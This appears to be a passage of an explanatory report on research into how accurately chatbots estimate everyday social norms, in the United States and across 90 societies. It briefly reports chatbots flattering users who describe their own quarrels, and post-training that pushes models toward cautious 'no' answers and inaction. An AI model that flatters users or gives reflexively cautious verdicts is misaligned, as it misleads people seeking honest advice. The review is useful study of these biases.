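Leaving oneself out of the question should remove much of a chatbot's tendency to flatter. Yes-or-no questions raise a different problem, because models tended to answer "no" both to a question and to its reverse. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) measured this tendency in four studies. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* (2025) gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Answering "no" when asked whether to leave the call to help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping, is a contradiction.

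In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Dolan (2025) describes studies of GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the first, the models and 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. The models favoured doing nothing more strongly than the people did. In the second, the researchers reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" swapped places while the choice stayed the same, and compared the models with 474 new participants. Unlike the people, the models leaned towards "no" whichever action it stood for. In an early version of their paper, Cheung and colleagues named GPT-4o as an exception. The models showed both tendencies again in a third study, which used everyday situations adapted from "Am I the Asshole?".

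None of these studies included questions about rudeness, but their findings can be applied to it. If the man at the birthday dinner asked whether leaving before the cake was rude, a chatbot that leans towards "no" would tell him it wasn't, and if he asked whether it was acceptable, the chatbot would also say it wasn't. He can check for this by asking both ways. If the answers conflict, they reveal the chatbot's bias but don't help him decide whether to leave. The preference for inaction could also mislead him. If he asks "Should I mention to my neighbour that his music is loud?", the chatbot may answer cautiously even where people expect to hear about such things directly.

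In the fourth study, researchers traced the cause by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: one with no post-training, one that its developers had tuned as a chatbot, and one tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases. The lean towards "no" therefore comes from post-training and not from what people wrote, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer norms from a chatbot's verdicts.

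Even the labels on the options can change the answer. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models chose differently in moral dilemmas when "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up. Their tests and Cheung's both used models from before 2026, and a current model may well be more consistent. A user can check whether it is for a particular question in under a minute.

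### "What would most people here think of…?"

This wording asks for what the man wants to know, and it has no approved answer that a helpful assistant might drift towards. It resembles the survey-style prompts that researchers have tested by comparing the answers with real ratings. It also lets the chatbot report a reaction without endorsing it, so "most guests would be a little hurt" needn't mean he did wrong.

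Asking what most people "here" would think works only if the chatbot knows whom "here" refers to. If it knows nothing about the family, it will assume default norms, probably American ones given its training text. "What would most people in a large Greek family in Melbourne think?" is a better question, provided that the training text contains enough about such families.

Mentioning what others have said can bias a chatbot's answer. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, lines such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points, the largest effect of any line they added. Part of that may be reasonable, since other people's reactions are evidence about a norm. But a user who wants an independent estimate would do better to leave those reactions out.

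Estimates are also less reliable where people disagree. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models with the spread of human judgements on 1,618 real dilemmas, and the models matched people only where people largely agreed. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's data, when more of the seven models agreed on blaming or clearing a poster, a larger share of Redditors gave the same verdict. If two or three chatbots disagree about the birthday dinner, that gives the user some warning that the guests might disagree too.

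The language of the question may matter as well. Li and colleagues found that translating a forum post into another language changed models' verdicts. By June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). A different answer would be fine if the chatbot took the language as a clue to where the dinner happened. But a Brazilian in Boston who asks in Portuguese about an American colleague's party needs an answer based on Boston's norms, and will have to tell the chatbot where the party is.

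## How accurately do chatbots estimate what most people in one country think?

A good chatbot can estimate how acceptable Americans find an everyday act more accurately than almost any single American's own opinion would. The evidence comes mainly from two studies by a team in Sweden, both using the same American survey. An earlier study by a separate group, *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024), had a similar result. It gave five chatbots a test of choosing suitable behaviour in social situations, and three of them outscored the 276 people who took it.

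### The American survey

Strimling and colleagues recruited their 555 participants in January 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They aimed for a balance of gender, age, political views and education. Each participant rated ten behaviours in each of five situations, making 50 combinations. Since only about 40 people rated each combination, a typical average was uncertain by about a third of a point (a median standard error of 0.32). Even a chatbot that gave the true national averages would therefore have missed the surveyed figures slightly.

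The researchers gave the chatbots one combination at a time, asked for a number with up to two decimals and no comment, and averaged five replies. They started in May 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, whose estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the survey averages (R² = 0.89). However, the combinations range from fighting in church to reading in the park, so even a system that recognised only the obvious cases would account for much of the variation.

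Comparing the chatbot with individuals is a harder test. For each participant, the researchers calculated the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between that person's 50 ratings and the survey averages. GPT-4.5's error was 0.68, smaller than that of any of the 555 participants. Some participants might have drawn harder combinations than others, so the researchers also compared each person with the chatbot on only the 50 combinations that person rated. The result was virtually identical.

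GPT-4.5 had one unfair advantage because participants could answer only in whole numbers. If an act's average is 4.5, a whole-number answer misses by at least half a point, however well the person knows the norm. When the researchers rounded GPT-4.5's estimates to remove this advantage, it still beat 553 of the 555 participants. In August 2025 they repeated the test with three newer models.

| | Error, with decimals | Error, whole numbers | Participants beaten, with decimals | Participants beaten, whole numbers |
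|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The paper's abstract gives GPT-4.5's percentage with decimals and the other three in whole numbers, which makes the older model's lead look larger than it was.

Claude Sonnet 4's estimates clustered at a few values, including 3.25, 4.25, 6.75 and 7.85. The gap between 4.25 and 6.75 covers the middle of the scale, where ratings fall when people are lukewarm or divided about an act. Claude probably tended to sort such acts into acceptable and unacceptable when their survey ratings were in between.

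### Where the estimates went wrong

Strimling and colleagues listed the ten combinations on which GPT-4.5 was furthest off, and checked how the newer models did on them. These are some of the surveyed averages and the models' estimates:

| | Survey | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | 3.02 | 8.85 | 7.85 | 8.42 |
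| Reading in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| Writing at a job interview | 4.94 | 7.37 | 7.45 | 1.25 | 8.00 |
| Drinking water at a job interview | 5.39 | 7.85 | 8.28 | 6.85 | 7.35 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |

Some of these errors may come from different readings of the phrase rather than from misjudging the norm. Strimling and colleagues suggest that participants took "reading in church" to mean reading hymns, prayers or scripture along with everyone else, while the models took it to mean a solitary and possibly disruptive activity. GPT-5 is an exception because it overestimated how acceptable reading in church is. Participants may also have disagreed about the meaning, in which case 6.43 would average ratings of two different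 acts. "Reading in class" and "writing at a job interview" are ambiguous in the same way. A question like "Can I read a novel on my phone during Mass?" is clearer, so errors of this type are probably less common in ordinary use.

Other errors are harder to excuse. All four models rated drinking a glass of water in a job interview as more acceptable than Americans did, and someone preparing for an interview might well ask about this. All four also rated mumbling at the movies far too low. The researchers attribute this to mumbling generally sounding bad, even though in a cinema it is the most considerate way to speak to a companion. They suspect that the error about kissing comes from fiction.

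### Why a second chatbot is a poor check

For the ten combinations that GPT-4.5 got most wrong, 24 of the three newer models' 30 estimates were wrong in the same direction as GPT-4.5's. Because those combinations were GPT-4.5's worst, Strimling and colleagues also compared errors across all 555. For every pair of models, they correlated the signed errors (the model's estimate minus the surveyed average). The correlations ranged from 0.29, for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to 0.60, for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unrelated errors would give correlations close to zero.

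A small part of this overlap is an artefact. When a surveyed average is too high by chance, every model's estimate looks too low. Given the survey's standard errors and the size of the models' errors, this probably adds about 0.1 to each correlation, which leaves most of the overlap unexplained. On the other hand, correlation doesn't capture a bias that applies equally to all combinations. If two models were both one point too strict about everything, their errors could still be uncorrelated. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, found a shared bias in all four models they tested, each of which rated behaviour as less acceptable, on average, than people in 90 societies did.

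Agreement between two chatbots is only weak evidence that their estimates are right, though disagreement is a useful warning. Americans rate reading in class at 7.89, but Claude Sonnet 4 estimated 2.15 and Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated 3.03, so a student who checked Claude's answer against Gemini's would have become more confident in a mistake. For writing at a job interview, Claude estimated 1.25 and Gemini estimated 8.00, a gap that would have alerted the student to a problem.

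Models also share errors on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option substantially more often than the third of the time expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, so choosing two of the best chatbots doesn't avoid shared errors. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters for comparison.

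### People gave opinions, chatbots gave predictions

The main objection to Strimling and colleagues' comparison is that participants gave their own ratings, while chatbots predicted the average. A tolerant person who knows that most people would rate swearing on a bus at 2 might still rate it at 7, and the comparison would count that as an error of 5.

In *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström argued that the bias ran the other way, in favour of humans, because the right answers were by definition what humans typically say. Both points have some merit, and it isn't obvious which matters more. Asking people to predict the average could even make them less accurate, since the Oregon landlords' own attitudes matched the average but their guesses about other landlords did not.

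Strimling and colleagues acknowledged the mismatch and called for a study that gave people and chatbots the same task. Four members of the team then ran one, published in *Communications AI & Computing* as *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 320 people and six models estimated the American averages for the same 555 combinations. The models clearly outperformed the average person.

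This answers the objection but supports a more modest claim. The first study found chatbots more accurate than at least 96% of individuals, whereas the second found them more accurate than the average individual. Even when asked for an average, people often gave extreme answers, as if each act were simply right or wrong. This raises their error considerably, because the average of 40 opinions is seldom 0 or 9. A person who answers 0 for an act that averages 2 has the norm right but still misses by two points. So some of the chatbots' advantage probably comes from avoiding extremes that averages seldom reach. That is useful to a survey researcher, but less useful to a guest who only wants to know whether an act is acceptable.

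### Why a crowd of people improves and a crowd of chatbots doesn't

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues also found that averaging people's estimates greatly improved accuracy, because each person was wrong in a different way, but averaging several models' estimates helped little, because their errors were alike. Combining estimates from people and models gave substantially more accurate results than using either alone.

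A standard formula explains the pattern. Suppose that n estimators have errors of the same typical size, s, that they don't lean in any direction overall, and that any two of them have errors with correlation ρ. The typical (root mean square) error of their average is

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the second term approaches zero, so averaging can never bring the error below s × √ρ. The average correlation between the four models in the first study was about 0.5. An illustrative value for people is 0.1, which is at the low end of the range for human forecasters. The table shows how much of a single estimator's error remains after averaging.

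| Estimates averaged | Errors correlated at 0.5 | Errors correlated at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 87% | 74% |
| 6 | 76% | 50% |
| 20 | 72% | 38% |

People's individual errors are larger than chatbots', but a group of people can still improve on a chatbot's estimate. In an illustrative case where a person's typical error is twice a chatbot's, six people together would do as well as one chatbot, and twenty people about as well as six chatbots. If the twenty people's errors were also unrelated to the six chatbots', averaging the two groups' estimates would remove nearly another 30% of the error.

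The same thing happens with other kinds of judgement. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, tested mixed groups of people and models on judgements prone to ethnic and gender bias, and found them more accurate and less biased. Groups of models quickly stopped improving under simple averaging, while groups of people improved steadily as they grew.

Someone who has asked one chatbot about a dinner party will usually learn more from asking a few friends than from asking a second chatbot, even if each friend is a worse judge of the national average. Friends may also know the hosts, which matters more than knowing the national average.

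### An average can hide a split

An accurate average can still describe people's views poorly when people disagree with one another. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, measured how much people agree about common sense and tested whether models reproduce the pattern. They used 4,407 short statements, ranging from plain facts to proverbs and political claims. Each of 2,046 Americans saw 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

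People disagreed even about familiar sayings. Of the 21 who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed and 9 didn't. A chatbot's answer that most people agree would be correct, but a user given only that answer would be surprised by how many don't.

Nguyen and colleagues scored each statement for how much of a community's common sense it was. If p is the share of people who agree with the statement, and a is the share who correctly predict the majority's view, then

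score = √(2 × |p − 0.5| × a)

The score is 0 when people are evenly divided, and 1 when they are unanimous and all know it. The statement "Experience is imperative to run a country" scored 0.83 because 86% agreed with it and 95% expected most others to agree.

The researchers then put the same two questions to 35 models. They treated the probability of a "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would say yes, and calculated the scores again. The best model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43. When the researchers randomly split the people into two halves, the halves' scores correlated at 0.60, so even the best model matched the human scores much less closely than another sample of people would have. GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.13. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, which made their imaginary populations nearly unanimous. Nguyen and colleagues suspect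 that this comes from post-training, which rewards a model for settling on one good answer.

They also scored the models as individuals, by how often a model agreed with the majority and how often it predicted the majority correctly. On this measure, 25 of the 35 models scored below the median person. The tasks were quite different from those in the American norms studies, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. Most of the statements weren't about manners, and most of the models were older. Answers were also limited to yes or no, so a model got no credit for placing an opinion accurately between the extremes, which is where chatbots beat people in the norms studies.

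The finding about splits is also limited because Nguyen and colleagues inferred the imaginary population from how confidently a model gave its own answer. They didn't ask any model what percentage of people would agree. A chatbot might answer that question better, but neither they nor Strimling and colleagues tested it. A user who suspects that people are divided would naturally ask it.

Newer research confirms that models handle divided opinion badly when they answer in their own voice. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares how often people and models choose each of two actions. Many models chose the same action almost every time even when people were split about evenly. They matched people much better when nearly everyone agreed. *Whose Norms?* (2026) finds that models' answers vary hardly any more on questions that people find contested. A chatbot's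 firm tone is therefore no sign that people agree. This also matters to a court asking what an ordinary person would think reasonable, because a divisive question may have no single ordinary view.

### Chatbots expect harsher reactions than people do

*Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict how people react to behaviour such as leaving a dinner early. The other guests might say something, complain to one another afterwards or let it pass. The person leaving may care more about these reactions than about how the others would rate the behaviour. One of the paper's authors is Bicchieri, whose definition of a social norm opened this subject.

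Researchers took 450 examples of norm-breaking from *Social Chemistry 101*, such as a man wearing his brother's underwear, and asked 871 Americans how observers would feel, what they would do and what they should do. The observers were close friends and family, acquaintances and colleagues, or strangers. Six models answered the same questions: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and three smaller models whose weights anyone can download.

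People expected reactions to depend heavily on how well the observer knew the offender:

| Observer | Does nothing | Confronts the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Close friends and family | 22% | 35% |
| Acquaintances and colleagues | 38% | 12.5% |
| Strangers | 60% | 8% |

A sister can complain about the underwear, but a stranger who did so would also be breaking a norm. The models predicted punishment too often, particularly gossip and verbal confrontation. The three commercial models and one of the smaller ones predicted inaction more often for strangers, but the models' predictions about strangers were still the least accurate. People also expected close friends and family to feel some of the shame or guilt themselves, which can lead them to apologise on the offender's behalf or speak to the offender privately. The models predicted these feelings much less often.

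When the question was what observers *should* do, the models' answers shifted from gossip to open confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The chatbots' error is therefore partly about what people think others should do, and advice based on that error could lead a user to confront someone when most people would say nothing.

These findings can be consistent with the flattery that other researchers found when users described their own quarrels, because the questions differ. A man who asks "Was I wrong to leave before the cake?" invites reassurance. If he asks "How will people react?", the chatbot may predict gossip and hurt feelings that never come. Asking about other people's reactions avoids some of the pressure to flatter, but the answer may be too pessimistic.

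Rai and colleagues suggest several possible causes, which their experiment can't separate. People write about outrage more readily than about letting something pass (reporting bias). Post-training may reward decisive answers, and safety training may encourage models to condemn bad behaviour openly.

The human answers are an imperfect standard. Each participant judged only three examples, agreement between them was moderate, and they reported how they expected observers to react, not reactions the researchers had seen. Rai and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how readily others enforce norms. If these participants did, the chatbots' predictions are further from real behaviour than the comparison suggests. The researchers also warn that pluralistic ignorance could occur on a larger scale if people who rely on these predictions come to believe that their neighbours are less forgiving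 than they really are.

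## Do chatbots know how norms differ from one society to another?

Someone about to move to Nairobi, or to meet a partner's parents in Seoul, wants to know how the norms there differ from the ones they know at home. Chatbots estimate American norms well, but they are much worse at estimating these differences. They make societies look far more alike than they are, and for most everyday behaviour they can barely tell stricter societies from more relaxed ones.

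The main evidence comes from the paper in which Eriksson and colleagues also found that models rate behaviour as less acceptable than people do. Most earlier tests had covered broad values or a few contested issues such as divorce, whereas this one used the same ordinary acts in every society.

### The survey of 90 societies

The human ratings come from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which an international network of researchers ran between July 2023 and May 2024 and described in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. Its 25,422 participants lived in 90 societies and answered in local languages. The study covered 150 scenarios, each combining one of 15 behaviours, such as arguing, flirting, eating or using a mobile phone, with one of 10 situations, such as a funeral, a bus, a library or a party. Participants rated them on a six-point scale from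 -2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each person rated only some of the scenarios, so a typical society's average for one scenario is based on 54 ratings.

In the survey, societies that put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but less permissive about behaviour that bothers other people in a particular situation. Societies therefore don't fall on a single scale from strict to relaxed, and a model that predicted norms only from how conservative a country is would get the differences backwards for some behaviours.

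Eriksson and colleagues gave GPT-5 one society and one scenario at a time, asked what average rating people there would give, and averaged five replies. They noticed two patterns and publicly registered a prediction that both would appear in newer models. They then tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both patterns recurred.

### Ranking acts is easier than ranking societies

When their estimates were compared with the survey, the chatbots did well at ranking the 150 scenarios within a single society but badly at ranking the 90 societies on a single scenario.

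| | Correlation across scenarios, within a society | Correlation across societies, for a scenario | Compression | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.85 |

An invented example shows how the same estimates can produce both correlations. Each cell gives the surveyed average followed by the chatbot's estimate.

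| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Correlation across societies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking at a party | 2.4 / 2.2 | 2.0 / 1.8 | 1.6 / 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Laughing on a bus | 0.4 / 0.8 | 1.2 / 1.0 | 0.8 / 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Singing in a library | -1.2 / -1.4 | -1.6 / -1.2 | -0.8 / -1.0 | 0.5 |
| Arguing at a funeral | -1.6 / -2.2 | -2.0 / -1.8 | -2.4 / -2.0 | -0.5 |

Within each society, the estimates for the different scenarios correlate with the survey at 0.98 or higher. When each scenario is compared across the three societies, the average correlation is only 0.25. Ratings differ by about four points between scenarios but by less than one between societies, so a chatbot can achieve a high correlation within each society just by rating a conversation at a party as more acceptable than an argument at a funeral. If it ignored the society's name and gave the same typical answers for all three,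 its correlations within each society would still be about 0.98.

Combining differences between questions with differences between countries makes a model look more accurate. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small open models answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey as if they were respondents in 30 countries. Across all questions and countries combined, the better model's correlation with the survey was 0.82. When Wang calculated the correlation separately for each question, the median was 0.44.

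The 90-society results are weak partly because the survey averages and the chatbots' replies vary by chance. Correcting for this variation raises the correlations across societies only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

### Societies made too alike

The other pattern that Eriksson and colleagues predicted concerns the size of the differences. For each scenario, they calculated

compression = standard deviation of the estimates across societies / standard deviation of the surveyed averages across societies

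The standard deviation measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average. A compression of 1 means the chatbot's estimates differ across societies as much as the surveyed averages do, and a value below 1 means they differ too little. In the invented table, the surveyed averages in each row span 0.8 points and the estimates span 0.4, so compression is 0.5. The actual compression values, averaged over all 150 scenarios, ranged from 0.43 to 0.49, or from 0.47 to 0.54 after correction for chance variation in the survey.

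The chatbots understated the differences between countries, but they didn't avoid extreme numbers in general. Within a society, they spread their ratings between 1.3 and 1.6 times as widely as respondents did, exaggerating the difference between good and bad acts.

A user might think of correcting for compression by doubling whatever difference a chatbot reports. That would usually make the estimate worse, because the differences so often point the wrong way. Suppose that a chatbot has the worldwide average for a scenario right, and that real societies typically lie 1 unit from it. With compression c and correlation r, the chatbot's typical error is then

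√(1 + c² − 2rc)

A chatbot that gave every society the worldwide average would have a compression of 0 and an error of 1. The error calculated from Gemini's average values is 0.95, compared with 0.99 for GPT-5 and 1.00 for Claude. Doubling the differences between societies in Gemini's answers would raise its error to 1.12. The calculation is rough because both values vary between scenarios and part of the error is survey noise. But it suggests that on a typical question, the chatbots' knowledge of a particular society makes their answers hardly more accurate than a good worldwide average.

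Language models understate differences between countries in life satisfaction as well as in manners. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) compares four models' predictions of people's life satisfaction with survey answers. Living in one country rather than another shifted actual satisfaction by between -2.1 and +1.0 points, after adjusting for factors such as income and health. All four models predicted much smaller shifts, even though the researchers had told them each person's country.

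### Kissing and reading the newspaper

The average correlation across societies conceals large differences between behaviours. These are GPT-5's correlations for nine of the fifteen, each averaged over the ten situations:

| Behaviour | Correlation across societies |
|---|---|
| Kissing on the mouth | 0.62 |
| Flirting | 0.58 |
| Cursing or swearing | 0.42 |
| Eating | 0.33 |
| Arguing | 0.16 |
| Using a mobile phone | 0.12 |
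| Bargaining | 0.12 |
| Reading a newspaper | 0.11 |
| Talking | 0.07 |

The other three models ranked the behaviours in much the same order. A traveller who asks whether couples kiss in public parks in a certain country can expect a moderately informative answer. Questions about talking on the bus or using a phone in a restaurant probably come up more often, but the answers may be little more than guesses.

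Eriksson and colleagues found that the models ranked societies best on behaviours that people considered vulgar. These weren't simply the least acceptable behaviours or the ones on which societies differed most. The survey had asked some participants what someone who disapproved of an act would see as its main problem, with options including that it was vulgar, was inconsiderate or lacked sense. The larger the share of "vulgar" answers, the better the models ranked societies, even after allowing for how much the societies differed. The share of "inconsiderate" answers showed no such link, and the models did slightly worse on acts seen as lacking sense than on others.

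The researchers' tentative explanation is that people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgar matters. This would fit writers' general tendency to leave out ordinary things. A guidebook is likely to warn visitors about kissing in the street, but few authors would compare how acceptable it is to read a newspaper in different countries' parks.

The evidence for a link with vulgarity is weaker than the 150 scenarios suggest, because they covered only 15 behaviours. Kissing, flirting and swearing scored far above the other twelve for vulgarity. The pattern held when any one behaviour was removed, but the researchers didn't report what happens with all three of those removed. Perhaps the pattern arises because two of the three are about sex and romance, which people write about constantly.

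### Are chatbots better on rich countries?

Chatbots made smaller errors about more developed societies. Eriksson and colleagues first removed any general tendency to rate a society too strictly or too leniently. They then compared the remaining error with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. The correlations were strong, ranging from -0.52 to -0.77.

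Chatbots may estimate norms better in more developed societies because rich countries produce more text for models to learn from, but the survey offers another possible explanation. In more developed societies, people's ratings spread further between acceptable and unacceptable acts, and the overall pattern was closer to the international average. Chatbots' estimates are also widely spread and fairly generic, so they would suit such societies even if the model knew nothing specific about them. When the researchers allowed for the spread of a society's ratings and their closeness to the average, only GPT-5 and Gemini kept any advantage in developed societies, and it was small. GPT-5.4 and Claude no longer showed a clear link between accuracy and development. However, the spread of a society's ratings is so closely correlated with its development that statistics can't cleanly separate the two.

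The quality of the survey data may also affect the results. About 39% of participants failed the attention checks, and the pass rate varied greatly between societies. Random answers pull an average towards the middle of the scale, so in societies where many people clicked at random, a chatbot could be marked wrong for an estimate close to the real norm.

### Asking in the local language

If a society's norms are recorded mostly in its own language, a chatbot might describe them better when asked in that language. Eriksson and colleagues tested this with 30 scenarios in 16 societies, including Brazil, Iran, Japan and Rwanda. Using the local language helped a little, lowering the average error by 0.02 to 0.11 points and raising the correlations across societies by 0.04 to 0.12.

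Asking in the local language increased the size of the differences between societies much more than their accuracy. Claude's compression rose from 0.41 to 0.82, most of the way to the surveyed spread, but its correlation across societies rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. To see where the extra differences came from, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. The extra differences were somewhat closer to the real ones for only two of the four models, and no model's change was clearly larger than its margin of error. A model may use a rating scale differently in Turkish than in German, which would create a difference between its ratings for the two countries that is unrelated to their manners.

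Algeria and Saudi Arabia allow a cleaner test, because participants in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire. If a chatbot fully captured the differences between the two countries, its estimated differences would rise one for one with the surveyed ones, a slope of 1. The slopes were between -0.02 and 0.10 when the researchers asked in English, and between -0.19 and 0.06 when they asked in Arabic, so none of the four models' estimates reflected how the two countries' norms differed.

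Research on values has found similar results. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, tested ten models and found that naming a culture brought answers closer to those of its people than changing the language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, whether acts such as tax evasion and divorce can be justified. They used each country's survey languages but never named the country. The model's answers varied between languages, but they differed less between Western countries and the rest of the world than people's answers did. On political violence, however, the model's answers varied more between countries than people's did.

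### When the user names no society

Eriksson and colleagues also had each model rate all 150 scenarios without naming a society, then compared these ratings with the model's estimates for each of 90 societies. The closest match was the United States for three models and Australia for Claude, whose second-closest match was the United States. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also ranked near the top.

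These answers, though, resembled the answers each model gave for the United States. When the researchers compared them with the surveyed norms instead, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest out of 90, depending on the model. An American who doesn't name the country will get much the same answer as one who does, but that answer isn't especially close to what Americans said in the survey.

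Naming a society in the question usually changes the answer only slightly. A model's estimates for one society differed by about 0.2 points on average from its mean estimates for all 90 societies, on a scale spanning five points. A user in Jakarta who adds "in Indonesia" to a question may get a reply that sounds local but contains nearly the same judgement as the reply without it.

Chatbots also tend to default to American views on broader values. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a questionnaire about cultural values and found that most gave answers closest to American values when no culture was specified. When told to answer for another country, seven of the eight shifted toward that country's values. The models had trouble with Japan and China, even though two of the eight came from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

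### Compared with the people who live there

In the American study, every chatbot came closer to the average than at least 96% of participants. Across the 90 societies, GPT-5.4 beat an average of 46% of respondents, GPT-5 55%, Gemini 58% and Claude 82%. The share ranged from 2% for GPT-5.4 in one society to 99% for Claude and Gemini in others. In the society where GPT-5.4 did worst, almost everyone's personal opinion was at least as close to the local norm as the chatbot's estimate. As in the American study, the comparison probably favours the chatbots, because people gave their own opinions in whole steps.

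Of the four chatbots, Claude beat the most people but had the lowest correlation across societies. Part of its lead came from being less strict overall, with ratings that were on average 0.19 points too low, compared with 0.64 for GPT-5.4. A chatbot can therefore be the best at estimating how acceptable something is in Kenya but the worst at estimating whether Kenyans mind it more than Germans do.

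### Norms of twenty years ago

Norms also change, and someone who has been away from a country for years may ask whether an old rule still holds. The Global Study of Everyday Norms compared its results with those of a 2000–2003 survey that covered 120 of the same scenarios in 26 of the same societies. It found that people had become more permissive overall but less permissive about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviours.

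Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate present ratings and ratings from twenty years earlier, then compared the difference with the measured change. Gemini got the direction of change right in 65% of scenarios. The other three models got it right in 46% to 52%, below the 56% they would have scored by always answering that norms had loosened.

Much of the models' success came from the scenarios about headphones, which people now wear in far more places than they did in 2003. Without those ten scenarios, the correlation between estimated and measured change was close to zero for GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude, and 0.35 for Gemini. Even Gemini greatly underestimated the size of the changes. The two surveys questioned different people with somewhat different instruments, so the measured change is uncertain too. Still, these models are unreliable for telling whether a custom has gone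 out of date.

### How good is the survey?

The Global Study of Everyday Norms did not use representative samples. Researchers recruited people by email, on social media and through survey companies. Across societies, about 70% of respondents were students, and the average age was 28. If the survey had mostly reached students in Lima, the comparison would count a chatbot's correct description of Peruvians in general as a mistake wherever it differed from those students' answers.

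Eriksson and colleagues offer two replies. The first is that the same participants also answered some questions used in nationally representative surveys, and the rankings of societies were similar in both. The correlations were 0.73 for views on matters such as divorce and abortion, 0.74 for gender equality and 0.85 for belief in God. This is reassuring, though the questions were about values rather than manners.

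Their second reply is that students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, with a correlation of 0.98 across societies. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because students made up most of the full samples and so were largely being compared with themselves. The researchers provided a better check by also asking GPT-5 specifically about university students. Its correlation with the student averages was 0.30, compared with 0.28 when they asked about people in general. If GPT-5 had accurate information about the norms and had merely been describing the wrong people, asking about students should have raised the correlation more.

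Students in different countries may also be more alike than their grandparents are. If so, the survey understates the real differences between societies, and the chatbots compress those differences more than it appears.

Aliah Zewail, Mohammad Atari and two colleagues reached similar conclusions in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked models how the average person in each of 48 countries would respond to statements about six moral values, including care, loyalty and purity. They then compared the estimates with answers from 90,802 people, weighted to match each country's mix of age and sex. Dolan's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (2026) reports that the models overestimated how strongly people in Western countries such as Canada hold these values, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle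 East and sub-Saharan Africa. They persisted when the researchers surveyed 4,666 more people in nine countries in local languages and asked the models in those languages too.

Zewail and Atari's team tested older models, mainly GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and their participants also came from the internet. They found that the models underestimated concern about purity in particular. This is compatible with the better results for vulgar behaviour, because a model may correctly predict that Moroccans object to public kissing more than Canadians do and still underestimate how much people in both countries care.

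### Missing knowledge or the wrong question?

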